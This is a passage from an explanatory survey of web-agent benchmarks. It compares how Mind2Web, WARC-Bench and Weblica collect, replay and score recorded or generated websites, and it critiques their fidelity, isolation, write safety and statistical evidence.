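Shi and colleagues trained agents through reinforcement learning and imitation of the demonstrations. The agents learned to complete a range of the tasks, but the researchers concluded that the gap between agents and people "remains large". The Decoder quotes this conclusion in an article about OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, whose developers used the codename "World of Bits 2" for the part that operates a computer.

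### How Mind2Web collected its pages

Mind2Web has 2,350 tasks, such as renting the cheapest SUV available from today. Deng and colleagues chose sites in 31 categories that were popular in the United States. Crowdworkers proposed the tasks and then demonstrated them in a browser with a recording tool. At each step, the worker selected an element on the page and an operation, such as clicking or typing, which the tool carried out. The tool saved the page's HTML and layout and recorded the network traffic.

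Some tasks involved write operations, such as posting a comment or scheduling an appointment. For these, workers could choose "Click (Fake)", which recorded a click without carrying it out. The benchmark can therefore test whether an agent would press the right button to schedule an appointment, but neither the worker nor the agent sees how the site would have responded.

The Mind2Web recordings contain fewer interruptions than ordinary browsing. Workers practised each task first, closing pop-ups and clearing CAPTCHAs before the recording began. Deng and colleagues then removed any remaining steps unrelated to the task, such as closing an advertisement. An agent tested on these pages therefore doesn't face the interruptions that lowered scores in StressWeb.

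New tasks were cheap to add. Workers received $0.80 for each accepted task, or about $1,900 for all 2,350, plus small payments for proposals and qualification bonuses. The researchers checked the 2,411 demonstrations themselves, discarding 61 and editing the descriptions of 390 others. Nobody had to write an evaluator for each task, because the recorded actions also served as the correct answers. In OSWorld, by comparison, students spent almost five hours per task.

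Deng and colleagues' agents saw only a shortened text version of each page. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), which introduced the SeeAct agent, later paired the pages with screenshots. People checked that each page displayed correctly and that the element to be clicked was visible. The cleaned test set has 1,013 tasks, down from 1,341, which suggests that saved copies of real pages don't always look like the originals.

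### Scoring against a recorded path

At each step of the Mind2Web test, the agent receives the task, a saved page and the actions the person had taken so far. It has to name the next element and what to do with it. The evaluator compares the answer with the recorded action, then moves on to the next saved page whatever the agent chose.

Suppose the task is to find black shoes in size 10, and the person filtered by size first and then by colour. An agent that starts with colour gets the first step wrong. For the second step, it receives the page with the size filter already applied and a history that lists selecting the size as its previous action. If the agent now chooses black, it gets the second step right. Its own plan would have found the same shoes on the real site, but it scores one step out of two and fails the task, because a task counts as completed only if every step matches.

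This method isolates tasks completely. The agent's answers change nothing, so testers can run the steps in any order or all at once without resetting anything. It is also completely write-safe, because a decision to buy something is only an answer for the evaluator to check. But the agent can't explore the site, read an error message or return to an earlier page after a mistake.

Deng and colleagues tested an agent called MindAct, in which a small language model selects 50 likely page elements and a larger one chooses among them. The version with the best step score got 52.0% of steps right on sites from its training data but completed only 5.2% of the tasks. On sites it had not seen, it got 38.9% of steps right. With GPT-4 as the larger model, MindAct completed one of the 50 tasks tried on familiar sites. These scores are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and the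 test counts many reasonable actions as wrong.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their evaluator accepts some alternatives, such as clicking the text inside a button instead of the button itself. But *ScribeAgent* (2024), a paper on an agent trained on recorded workflows, reports that the evaluator still rejected some elements that did the same thing as the recorded one. Its agent also lost points for clicking a text field before typing, because the correct action in Mind2Web is to type immediately.

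### How much path matching distorts the scores

Röder, Juneja and colleagues (2025) examined the errors of an agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents*. They judged 39.2% of the errors to be reasonable actions, such as opening the Nike brand page instead of the "Shoes" category when the task was to buy Nike shoes. In another 11.4%, the agent used filters differently or in a different order. A further 7.6% seemed to come from faults in the dataset. That leaves about 42% as clear mistakes by the agent.

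Röder and colleagues then changed the scoring to accept some alternatives, which raised scores by up to 8.3%. This increase probably understates the problem, because they looked for alternatives only among the other steps of the same recorded path. They could accept filters applied in a different order, but not a visit to the Nike page, which the person had never opened.

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* gives a more direct comparison by testing agents on 90 Mind2Web tasks offline and on live sites. The researchers updated the dates and replaced tasks that no longer worked. A person watched the live tests for harmful actions and judged whether the agent had succeeded. FLAN-T5-XL is a small model trained on Mind2Web's recorded paths. In the last row, people located the element that SeeAct had described.

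| Agent | Live sites | Every step matches the recording | At most one step differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 8.9% | 4.4% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4 | 13.3% | 1.1% | 12.2% |
| SeeAct with GPT-4V | 37.8% | 3.3% | 12.2% |
| SeeAct with human help | 51.1% | 13.3% | 27.8% |

SeeAct with GPT-4V completed three of the 90 tasks when every step had to match the recording, but 34 on live sites. The paper attributes the gap to the fact that a task can be completed in more than one way. An agent on a live site can also notice a wrong click and go back, which may have contributed, but the comparison can't separate the two causes.

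The recorded paths also gave a misleading ranking. When every step had to match, FLAN-T5-XL completed four tasks, one more than SeeAct with GPT-4V, and it also did better on individual steps. On live sites it completed eight, far fewer than SeeAct. FLAN-T5-XL was trained on the same kind of demonstrations that the test used as correct answers, which probably helped it match them without making it equally good at using websites.

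Path matching can even overestimate an agent. If the evaluator allows one wrong step, FLAN-T5-XL passes 24.4% of the tasks, almost three times its score on live sites. After a wrong step, the test returns the agent to the correct page, but on a live site the agent has to get back there by itself.

*GUI-Libra* (2026), a paper on training GUI agents, uses a simplified example to show how an agent can match a recording more often yet make worse decisions. Suppose two actions would work, but the recording contains only one. An agent that chooses each half the time matches the recording 50% of the time without ever making a mistake. Another agent matches it 60% of the time but chooses an action that doesn't work the other 40%. Training an agent to match recordings can also make it less likely to try the alternatives it needs when its first plan fails.

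### Later uses of recorded paths

Some researchers responded by returning to live sites. *WebCanvas* (2024) moved Mind2Web tasks online and scored whether agents reached certain intermediate states, whatever actions they took. GPT-4 completed 23.1% of these tasks, the highest rate among the models compared. Xue and colleagues later built Online-Mind2Web, also from Mind2Web.

Other researchers kept the recordings but added more routes. *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks for older adults, uses human recordings of several valid ways to do each task. It merges matching screens into a graph, and an agent passes if its actions lead through the graph to the final screen. The agent doesn't have to follow one person's path, but it still fails if it takes a valid route that nobody recorded.

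Researchers also still score agents against a single path because it makes small differences easier to measure. In *Guides That Cause Actions*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) used 5,293 steps from successful WebArena runs to build a test that gives the same model the same score every time. They used it to study whether an agent chooses elements better when it also writes a short explanation for the user. Its choices improved by 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points, a difference that ordinary variation between live runs could easily hide.

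Their fine-tuned small open models also outscored GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had not received the same training. Given FLAN-T5-XL's results, the small models may simply be better at matching the recorded steps, so their scores are weak evidence that they would do better on working sites.

### Saved pages and interactive replay

In the search for black shoes, an agent using Mind2Web's saved pages is marked wrong if it chooses the colour first, and it then sees the result of the person's action instead of its own. With a traffic replay, the browser carries out the agent's click. If the site's JavaScript can filter the list without contacting the server, the black shoes appear and the agent can then choose the size. The evaluator can check the final page regardless of the order in which the agent applied the filters.

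The replay may fail if an agent selects black before choosing a size and the browser has to request the results from the server. The person who made the recording selected the size first, so the recording contains responses for size 10 and for black shoes in size 10, but not for black shoes in all sizes. In an interactive replay, an agent can therefore take a different route only where the browser can produce the result itself or the recording contains the necessary responses.

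Mind2Web includes the recorded network traffic, which Deng and colleagues suggested future researchers could use to allow some replay and exploration. But the traffic is incomplete where workers used "Click (Fake)". The tool didn't carry out those clicks, so the site never sent a confirmation that a replay could return.

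## WARC-Bench: replaying web archive files

WARC-Bench offers the interactive replay that Mind2Web's saved pages lack. Srivastava and colleagues recorded real websites as WARC files and served them to an ordinary browser, where the agent can click, type and scroll freely. World of Bits also replayed recorded websites, but its recordings covered only flight forms and question answering.

Each WARC-Bench task is a "subtask", a part of a longer job that a person can finish in 1 to 20 actions. In their slides for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Srivastava and colleagues split creating a GitHub repository into five subtasks: setting the owner, entering a name, entering a description, making the repository private and setting the license to "None". Other subtasks involve scrolling through a table to find a figure, editing spreadsheet cells or dragging a slider.

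The benchmark has 438 evaluation tasks. The 200 test tasks all use recordings of real sites. Of the 238 development tasks, 60 use real sites and 178 use synthetic ones. Another 1,059 synthetic tasks are for training. In total, the benchmark uses 29 real sites, including GitHub, Zendesk, Google Earth and the health provider Kaiser Permanente, and 62 synthetic sites that a language model generated.

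Srivastava and colleagues claim that recordings closely match real sites, isolate every run, prevent real writes, and make the benchmark easy to extend.

### Making and replaying a recording

A tester makes a WARC file by visiting a site through a recording program. The documentation for Servo, an open-source browser engine, explains how to do this with pywb. The tester creates an empty collection, starts pywb with internet access and recording switched on, and opens the site through pywb's local address. As the tester browses, pywb fetches each page from the real site and saves the traffic in a compressed WARC file. To replay a page, the tester restarts pywb and opens the page from the collection.

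WARC-Bench has its own small replay program, which works with an automated version of Chromium. The program returns the stored HTML, style sheets, scripts and images as the browser requests them, and it shows an error if a requested file isn't stored.

Whoever records a site has to anticipate what agents will do. If a menu loads its contents only when opened, that person must open it while recording, or the agent will find it empty.

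An agent that reaches an error can go back and try another route, but the errors can also reveal which route is correct. If five links on a page lead to errors and one works, the agent can guess that the recorder needed the working link for the task. This matters less for subtasks that take place on one page than it would for longer tasks.

A recording of a logged-in page can also contain passwords or session tokens. *TRACE*, another system that turns recorded browsing sessions into offline test sites, extracts these credentials so testers can replace them with dummy values before sharing a recording.

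### How a task reaches a verdict

Each WARC-Bench task combines one archive with a goal and an evaluator. The task's settings also give the starting address and can include the time of the recording. The goal has to lead to one definite final page state, because the evaluator checks only the result, not the steps.

WARC-Bench has four types of evaluator. A script evaluator runs a line of JavaScript in the page, and a URL evaluator checks the page's address. String and JSON evaluators mostly check answers to questions. For example, the expected answer to a question about towing charges is {'total_tow_fee': 657}, written in JSON, a text format for labelled data.

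Srivastava and colleagues give this example of a script evaluator:

`document.querySelector('#riskslider').value=='4'`

Suppose the goal is to set a risk slider to 4. The agent receives a screenshot, finds the slider's handle and gives one pair of coordinates for pressing the mouse button and another for releasing it. The browser performs the drag, and the page's script updates the slider's value. If the handle lands on 5, the agent can see this in the next screenshot and correct it. When the agent declares the task complete, the evaluator checks whether the value of the element named "riskslider" is 4.

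The agent passes whether it drags the handle or uses the arrow keys. It also passes if it accidentally changed another setting, because this evaluator reads only one value. On a site where the user has to save the new setting, the slider's value wouldn't show whether the server had accepted the change.

Dragging is a useful skill to test because, as Pham-Dinh and colleagues found, other benchmarks largely ignore it.

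Date pickers also suit replay, because the script that displays the months usually runs in the browser. One goal is to select 21 March 2025 as the departure date and 21 April 2025 as the return date. On a travel site, however, the script may check the computer's clock and block past dates. If it does, the agent could not select either date in a replay at the end of 2026, although the task worked when the recording was new. Testers can avoid this by setting the browser's clock to the time of the recording.

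The goals have to be precise. One asks the agent to show only open support tickets and to leave the filter menu open so the user can check the selection. An agent that chose the right filter and then closed the menu would have done what most users want but might fail. Another goal is to swap the departure and arrival airports "in 1 step". An agent that retyped both airports would produce the same final page, so an evaluator that checks only that page wouldn't detect the extra steps.

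### How closely a replay matches the original

Srivastava and colleagues write that their environments fully replicate real websites, although they acknowledge that unrecorded interactions can fail.

In *Web Execution Bundles*, Hantke, Snyder and colleagues (2025) measured how a page's behavior changes in replay. They opened thousands of popular sites, recorded the traffic in WARC files and replayed each file with pywb. During both the original visit and the replay, they counted how often the page's scripts called certain browser functions, including some that handle the page's styles and others that pass messages between scripts.

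The comparison covers 8,150 sites and 42,179 counts, one for each function that each site used. In the WARC replays, 54% of the counts matched the original visit, 42% were lower and 4% were higher. The average difference across sites was 13.3%.

Many of the missing calls depended on a live server. Sites that used Cloudflare's bot protection tended to make fewer calls in replay. One Google advertisement loaded after a few seconds on the live site but remained a static logo in replay. Where replay produced more calls, the researchers' explanation is that stored responses arrive without the usual network delay, so some recurring calls start earlier.

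These figures don't mean that 46% of tasks would fail, because a missing advertisement changes the counts but probably doesn't stop an agent from choosing a date. Two visits to the same live site would also differ somewhat, and the study doesn't measure by how much. Hantke and colleagues have a stake in the result, because they propose a new archive format that records what the browser did as well as what it received.

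However, the researchers tested only what happened as pages loaded. An agent's clicks can trigger further requests, which may be missing from the recording. In a separate test, the researchers looked for code that scripts had added to page elements to respond to events such as clicks. One common type appeared on 1,644 sites during the original visits but on only 1,472 in the WARC replays, about 10% fewer. Some buttons and menus may therefore respond differently in a replay even when the page looks right.

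The 29 real sites in WARC-Bench probably replay better than this average, because Srivastava and colleagues chose sites that they could record and wrote tasks to suit the recordings. But their evidence for high fidelity is mainly the method itself. It would be more convincing to give the same agent a sample of harmless subtasks on both the live sites and fresh recordings of them, then compare the success rates.

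Choosing recordable sites also limits what the benchmark covers, because sites that use Cloudflare or otherwise block robots often can't be archived. Live benchmarks have the same access problem, but with an archive it can occur only during recording. Once a site has been recorded, it can't block later tests.

The same recording can replay differently as browsers change. Hantke and colleagues give the example of secure pages that load scripts over an insecure connection. Chromium allowed this before 2015 and later began to block it, so an old page may lose some functions in a modern browser. Differences in operating system and language settings can also affect a replay. Testers who want comparable scores over several years should keep the browser version and settings along with the WARC files.

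### Why not use the Wayback Machine?

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine already holds copies of a vast number of web pages, which might save testers from recording their own. Ishmam and Marino considered using it for TimeWarp, which needed old designs of familiar sites, but decided to build the designs themselves.

Pages that were never archived produce errors. For the 2001 version of Wikipedia, Ishmam and Marino couldn't find any individual article pages, so they worked out an article design from the main page.

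The Wayback Machine also limits how many requests a visitor can send, so one agent's traffic could stop another agent's pages from loading, as on a live site. Large tests or many parallel runs would need permission from the Internet Archive.

WARC-Bench avoids the request limit because its files are on the tester's own machines. It also has fewer missing pages, because the person making a recording can visit the pages that a planned task requires. However, testers can record only the current versions of sites. To test an agent on a shop from 2005, they have to rely on whatever someone saved at the time or rebuild the shop as TimeWarp's developers did.

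### Isolation and writes

Each WARC-Bench run uses its own copy of the recorded site. Agents share no database, so one agent's changes can't appear in another's run. The late writes that Casheekar and Tangirala produced in their experiment can't occur either, because no server stores anything. When a run ends, the tester closes the browser and opens a new copy, which is simpler than resetting a WebArena container.

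The environments are also easy to run in parallel. Srivastava and colleagues ran 256 at once across several machines to train a model on the synthetic tasks.

Even in isolation, two runs that start from the same files may not show exactly the same page. Hantke and colleagues point out that the recorded scripts can still read the current time, generate random numbers or react to how quickly a response arrives. Fixing the clock and the random numbers would remove much of this variation.

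Write safety is the design's clearest strength, because Srivastava and colleagues' program returns an error on a cache miss instead of forwarding the request to the real site. Testers who use other replay software can prevent requests from reaching the real site by disconnecting the browser from the internet.

But as with the restaurant booking, the agent can't see the real result of a write. In the GitHub example, a recording can test whether the agent sets the owner, name and visibility correctly, but it can't show how the server responds when the agent presses the button to create the repository.

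The benchmark therefore can't test whether an agent notices that a name is taken, chooses another and confirms that the repository exists. A message that depends on other users' data normally has to come from the server. The benchmark can test how an agent handles some other errors, such as an empty required field or a badly formatted email address, because scripts in the browser can often detect them. The project page by Srivastava and colleagues lists filling in forms with validation among the types of task.

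### What a new site or task costs

Testers can add a site to WARC-Bench by recording it with tools the developers provide. This takes far less work than building a WebArena site or a purpose-built replica. Recording also lets agents practise on commercial software, such as Zendesk, whose code testers cannot install.

Writing tasks takes more work. Srivastava and colleagues wrote 260 by hand for the real sites, about nine per site. To write a script evaluator, someone has to find the right element in the page's code and work out how it stores the chosen value, since a visible "40" may be stored as "4".

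Synthetic sites take less work to build because a language model generates the pages, goals and evaluators together. People still have to check that each task is possible and its evaluator correct, but Srivastava and colleagues found this process much faster than writing everything by hand. The 62 synthetic sites have 1,237 tasks, about 20 per site.

A new task can also require a new recording. Someone adding a task about refunds to WebArena's shop can use the existing refund pages, but a recording includes those pages only if they were opened during the original recording. If the live site has changed since then, the new recording will have a different design, and the tester will have two versions of the site.

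### The comparison with other benchmarks

Srivastava and colleagues support their claims with a table comparing WARC-Bench with four other benchmarks. The ratings below use "yes" and "no" in place of the table's ticks and crosses. The Mind2Web entry refers to the version with screenshots.

| Benchmark | Interactive | Isolated tasks | Fixed rules for scoring the final state | Diverse observations | Scalable |
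|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Online-Mind2Web | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| WebArena | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| OSWorld | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| WARC-Bench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The isolation ratings are inconsistent. WebArena's "no" reflects how people usually run it, while OSWorld gets a "yes" even though a snapshot can't reset its Google Drive tasks. Both benchmarks isolate most of their tasks if the tester resets the environment properly.

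The scoring column has exceptions too. WebArena originally used GPT-4 to judge some answers, and some of OSWorld's evaluators depend on live websites.

WARC-Bench is the only benchmark with a "yes" for scalability. It is clearly easier to extend with new sites than WebArena. Its advantage over Online-Mind2Web is less clear, because a tester can add any accessible public site to Online-Mind2Web without recording it, and WebJudge can score a new task without a custom program. But Online-Mind2Web's tasks go out of date, and WebJudge makes more mistakes than a well-written script. Mind2Web's tasks were also easy to add, but its scoring was much worse.

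The table has no column for fidelity or write safety, although Srivastava and colleagues present both as advantages of their design. WARC-Bench would rank above Online-Mind2Web on write safety, because Online-Mind2Web relies on harmless tasks. The table also has no column for whether writes take effect. WebArena and OSWorld would rank higher there, because an agent can place an order or save a file and then find it again. Without that column, WARC-Bench appears to match or beat the others in every respect, although it gives up complete transactions to get easily made copies of real pages.

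### Scores on synthetic and real sites

Srivastava and colleagues tested most models with their own agent program, which relies entirely on screenshots and keeps a record of the last five steps. The table gives some of the results, averaged over three runs. The tuned Qwen model is their version of the open model Qwen2.5-VL 72B. They trained it first on about 12,000 examples from stronger models, then on its own attempts at the synthetic training tasks.

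| Model | Synthetic development tasks | Real development tasks | Real test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3% | 81.7% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83.0% | 78.9% | 59.8% |
| Tuned Qwen 72B | 87.6% | 76.7% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 61.7% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's agent program | 79.9% | 76.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 64.2% | 51.7% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o | 7.9% | 14.5% | 9.2% |

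Srivastava and colleagues conclude that agents do worse on real sites than on synthetic ones, and they see this as a reason to include real sites in benchmarks. Results on the development tasks partly support their conclusion. GPT-5 scored 11 points lower on the real sites, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 2.6 points lower and GPT-4o scored higher.

The larger drop was between the real development tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4 scored 81.7%, and the test tasks, where it scored 64.8%. Every other model also did worse on the test tasks. Both sets use recordings of real sites, so realism alone can't explain this drop. The test tasks may involve harder pages or longer sequences of actions, or more of their evaluators may be wrong, but the scores don't show which.

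Three people who hadn't helped create the benchmark completed an average of 87.1% of the 60 real development tasks, or about 52 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 81.7% of the same tasks, or about 49. With so few tasks, that gap could easily be due to chance. The model's 64.8% score comes from the test set, so comparing it with the human result would be misleading.

People lost points partly because they struggled to find information in long texts, such as the rules for calculating a towing fee, and partly because they wrote correct answers in slightly the wrong format. The original WebArena had the same scoring problem. Without a human score for the test set, it's hard to say how many of its 200 tasks a careful agent could pass.

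Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost 18 points higher with Srivastava and colleagues' agent program than with Anthropic's. Srivastava and colleagues had to write the code connecting Anthropic's program to their browser, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, a single WARC-Bench score is a poor measure of the model alone because it also depends on the software used to run the model.

The benchmark's 200 tasks are too few to reliably separate models with similar scores. The one-point gap between the tuned Qwen model and GPT-5 amounts to two tasks, while a score of 64.8% has a margin of error of nearly seven points, and more if tasks on the same site tend to succeed or fail together.

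Training on synthetic pages improved the tuned model's performance on recordings of real ones. Its score rose by 9.4 points on the synthetic development tasks, 7.8 on the real development tasks and 4.0 on the test tasks. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters gained 7.5 points on the synthetic tasks but none on the real development tasks and only 1.8 on the test tasks.

In their ICLR slides, Srivastava and colleagues still listed 64.8% as the highest test score. All the models they tested came out in 2025 or earlier, and agents have improved a lot since then. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, about 25 points above the best score that XLANG Lab reported a year earlier. The WARC-Bench results are therefore only weak evidence that date pickers and menus are still difficult for the strongest agents.

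### Does WARC-Bench predict performance on longer tasks?

Srivastava and colleagues argue that WARC-Bench tracks performance on WebArena better than two other tests of basic skills, MiniWoB++ and ScreenSpot V2. MiniWoB++ is a set of small hand-made pages that grew out of World of Bits. In ScreenSpot V2, a model sees a screenshot and has to click on a described element. The researchers tested six models on all four benchmarks, leaving out WebArena's map tasks.

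| Model | WARC-Bench test set | WebArena | MiniWoB++ | ScreenSpot V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.8% | 38.0% | 71.7% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5 | 51.3% | 34.1% | 52.3% | 26.4% |
| Tuned Qwen 72B | 52.3% | 26.8% | 59.2% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 37.3% | 15.7% | 53.9% | 88.1% |
| Tuned Qwen 7B | 29.2% | 7.3% | 36.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.7% | 3.1% | 12.5% | 51.6% |

A rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks order the models, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. For six models, the formula is 1 − 6D/210, where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank.

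The model rankings on WARC-Bench and WebArena differ only in that GPT-5 and the tuned Qwen 72B swap adjacent places. The sum of squared rank differences (D) is therefore 2, and the rank correlation is about 0.94. For MiniWoB++, D is 6 and the correlation is 0.83. For ScreenSpot V2, D is 28 and the correlation is only 0.20.

WARC-Bench has the stronger correlation with WebArena, but the comparison depends heavily on GPT-5. Without GPT-5, the other five models rank in exactly the same order on WARC-Bench, MiniWoB++ and WebArena, and ScreenSpot's correlation rises from 0.20 to 0.70. Even with GPT-5 included, raising its MiniWoB++ score by less than two points would have moved it above Qwen2.5-VL 72B and given MiniWoB++ the same correlation as WARC-Bench, 0.94. The data therefore don't show that recordings of real sites predict WebArena scores better than simple hand-made pages do.

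The choice of models also makes a high correlation likely. The six models range from a small one that fails almost everything to one of the best available at the time, and many tests would rank those two correctly. Two of the six are tuned versions of two others, so they aren't independent examples. A useful test would compare more models with similar WebArena scores, since developers need help choosing between those.

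Srivastava and colleagues also tested more directly whether subtask skills matter. They used WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 WebArena tasks, with one model as a planner that broke each task into subtasks and another as an executor that carried them out. They changed one model at a time to see how much each role affected the result.

Replacing the original Qwen 72B executor with the tuned version raised the success rate from 31.8% to 35.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, and from 22.4% to 24.6% with the original Qwen model as the planner. The second increase could be ordinary variation between runs. The tuned model had scored 15 points higher than the original on WARC-Bench, so only a small part of that improvement carried over to the longer tasks.

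The planner made more difference. With the tuned Qwen model as the executor, replacing the Qwen planner with Claude Sonnet 4 raised the success rate from 24.6% to 35.8%. Claude Sonnet 4 working alone scored about the same, 36.3%. This suggests that developers can give the clicking and typing to a cheaper model that does well on subtasks, but still need a strong model to choose the subtasks.

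## Weblica: recorded and generated sites compared as training grounds

WARC-Bench trained a model on generated sites and tested it partly on recordings of real ones. Weblica, which Apple researchers released in May 2026, uses both recorded and generated sites for training, then tests the agents on live sites. Kar and colleagues trained one version of a model only on recorded sites and another only on generated sites, a rare direct comparison of archived and simulated environments. Their results show which kind of site improved an agent more through training, but not which kind would give a more accurate score as a benchmark.

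### Why training needs repeatable sites

Kar and colleagues started with Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model, and gave it only screenshots and the page's URL as input. They first trained it to imitate 51,700 successful runs by a larger model, then used reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempted each task four times and GPT-4o judged every attempt. Its judgments matched human judgments 88% of the time.

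Each attempt's training signal is its reward minus the group's average. If one of four attempts succeeds, it gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the other three get −0.25 each, so the model becomes more likely to repeat what worked. If all four succeed or all four fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

On a live site, a bot check might stop two of the four attempts, and the model would learn from a difference in results it didn't cause. Weblica avoids this by serving both its recorded and generated sites from the researchers' own machines.

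### Rules for cache misses

The recorded half replays stored traffic, as WARC-Bench does, but an automated process prepares each site:

1. An agent running on Qwen3-VL 32B attempts a task on the live site while a program stores every request and response.
2. The program replays the session and lists the requests that have no match in the recording.
3. It compares each of these cache misses with similar recorded requests to find the parameters that changed between visits, such as timestamps and session tokens.
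4. The process writes rules for that site that ignore these parameters. It also invents responses for requests that don't affect the task, such as those to analytics services.
5. It replays the session with the network cut off to check that the rules work.

Suppose a shop's page sends this request during recording:

`GET /search?q=lamp&page=1&request-id=a81f&time=1012`

During replay, the page's script generates a new ID and reads the clock again:

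`GET /search?q=lamp&page=1&request-id=c3d7&time=1547`

Weblica controls browsers with Playwright. Playwright's *Mock APIs* describes a built-in replay function that requires the whole address to match and, for POST requests, the contents too. The second request would fail under such strict matching.

A rule that removes `request-id` and `time` reduces both requests to `GET /search?q=lamp&page=1`, so the program can return the stored list of lamps. A search for "desk" still causes a cache miss, because the rule keeps the search term and can't supply a page that nobody recorded.

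A matching rule that ignores too much can be worse than a cache miss. If a rule removed the `page` parameter, an agent that opened the second page of results would see the first page again, with no error. Weblica's program tries looser matches when a strict one fails, which makes such mistakes more likely. The final check may not catch them because it only repeats a session that already worked.

Sometimes the replay software also has to change the stored response. In an example from pywb's *Rewriter*, a page asks the server to send data through a function called `jQuery123`, but the stored response uses `jQuery456`. The software has to change the name to match the request, or the page will receive data it can't use.

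### Which recordings remained

The recorded tasks come from an existing pool. In *Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents*, Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write one task for each of about 150,000 websites. Kar and colleagues used a later version of this pool and kept only the sessions in which their agent completed the task under replay, which left 15,600 environments.

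The filter favours sites that replay well and tasks that the larger model could already do. That is reasonable for training a smaller model, which learns nothing from tasks it always fails. But the 15,600 sites are therefore not a representative sample of the web, and can't be used to estimate how often the rules would work on a randomly chosen site.

Even on these sites, an agent in training may try a route that the recording doesn't cover. If the agent was making reasonable progress when the page stopped working, GPT-4o can label the attempt a "website failure", and the training then discards that attempt. The agent isn't penalised for the missing page, but it doesn't learn whether its route would have worked.

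The task pool limits the recordings further. Trabucco and colleagues told their language model to skip sites that require a login and to write only tasks that retrieve information, typically ones like finding the price of a monitor or looking up the history of the Eiffel Tower. Write safety while recording on live sites therefore depends on the tasks being harmless, as it does in WebVoyager. If the later version of the pool followed the same instructions, the recorded half contains hardly any write operations.

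### Generated sites that remember changes

Kar and colleagues added generated sites partly because recordings can't easily support stateful tasks, in which later pages depend on what the agent did earlier. In one generated task, the agent must change a motocross rider's number from 42 to 77, rename the team and save both changes. A recorded profile page would show 42 again after a reload, but the generated site keeps the new number in localStorage, as REAL's sites do.

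Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote these sites in plain HTML, CSS and JavaScript. It took screenshots of each site and revised it until the pages and tasks seemed to work. Like WebForge's sites, these run without a server.

Each site combines a skill to practise, such as choosing a date, with one of 1,160 subjects and one of 961 visual styles. Without assigned subjects and styles, the coding agent kept producing similar sites. The researchers used 2,560 sites with 44,227 tasks for training, and held back another 250 sites with 500 tasks for testing.

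The list of skills came from Online-Mind2Web. An agent attempted the benchmark's tasks, and GPT-5.2 identified the skills involved from the screenshots. Kar and colleagues also tested their trained models on Online-Mind2Web. The generated sites didn't train the models on the benchmark's tasks, but they did target the skills it measures. The recorded sites weren't tailored to those skills, so the benchmark favours the generated sites.

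### Results on live sites

The table gives success rates on three benchmarks that run on live sites, with one attempt of up to 30 steps per task. WebTailBench covers less common kinds of web task, and DeepShop covers shopping.

| Benchmark | Untrained model | Recorded sites only | Generated sites only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 28.6% | 35.3% | 39.2% |
| WebTailBench | 21.8% | 30.2% | 33.5% |
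| DeepShop | 24.1% | 35.8% | 34.2% |
| Average | 24.8% | 33.8% | 35.6% |

Training on recorded sites raised the average score by 9.0 points and training on generated sites raised it by 10.8, so the choice between them mattered much less than the training itself. Part of each gain probably came from the imitation stage, although Kar and colleagues found that reinforcement learning contributed more.

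Mixing the two kinds of site brought no further gain. The paper describes a training set of 20,000 tasks, half recorded and half generated, but its main model, Weblica-8B, has the same scores as the generated-only model on all three benchmarks, to the first decimal place. A model trained on a mixture would be very unlikely to match that closely, so Weblica-8B almost certainly used only generated sites for reinforcement learning. Its 39.2% is therefore evidence for generated sites, not for combining them with recordings.

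The failed mixtures of recorded and generated tasks are only weak evidence that recordings add nothing. Kar and colleagues call them initial attempts and expect that a better-designed sequence of the two could still help.

Kar and colleagues repeated each experiment three times. Weblica-8B's scores had a standard deviation of 0.9 points on Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench, so its leads of 3.9 and 3.3 points are probably more than variation between repeats. On DeepShop the standard deviation was 1.7 points, slightly more than the recorded-only model's lead. The WebTailBench result is the best evidence for the generated sites, because the researchers didn't use that benchmark to choose which skills to practise.

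### Realism, stored changes and task quality

The recorded sites have the layouts and content of real pages, but the agent trained on the simpler generated sites did better on two of the three benchmarks. The tasks also differed, so this result doesn't show that realism is unimportant. If practice at filling in forms and saving changes improved the agent, the generated sites may have been better for training despite being less realistic.

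The number of sites doesn't obviously explain the result. The recorded half has about six times as many sites, but the generated half has almost three times as many tasks.

Task quality may also have differed. An agent had completed every recorded task at least once under replay, while the coding agent checked the tasks it generated itself. But the examples of generated tasks have detailed success criteria. One task about adding a painkiller to a medication list has nine, including the correct dosage and a final success message, which makes the result easier for GPT-4o to judge.

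Site quality can affect training even when all the sites are synthetic. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that training in verified synthetic environments improved results on all three of its outside benchmarks. The gains were largest on the two that most resembled the training tasks.

*Fara-1.5* (2026) gives some evidence that resemblance to the target site helps. Its developers generated replicas of Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub and trained a model on runs from them. That model did better on the four live sites than one trained only on a small amount of data from other sites, but the improvement could come partly from having more training data.

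A cleaner comparison of Weblica's recorded and generated sites would limit the generated sites to look-up tasks like those in the recordings. If the generated-only model lost its lead, stored changes would probably explain the original advantage. If it kept the lead, the cause would more likely be something else, such as the choice of skills, clearer success criteria or fewer broken pages.

### Faster actions, but a smaller gain overall

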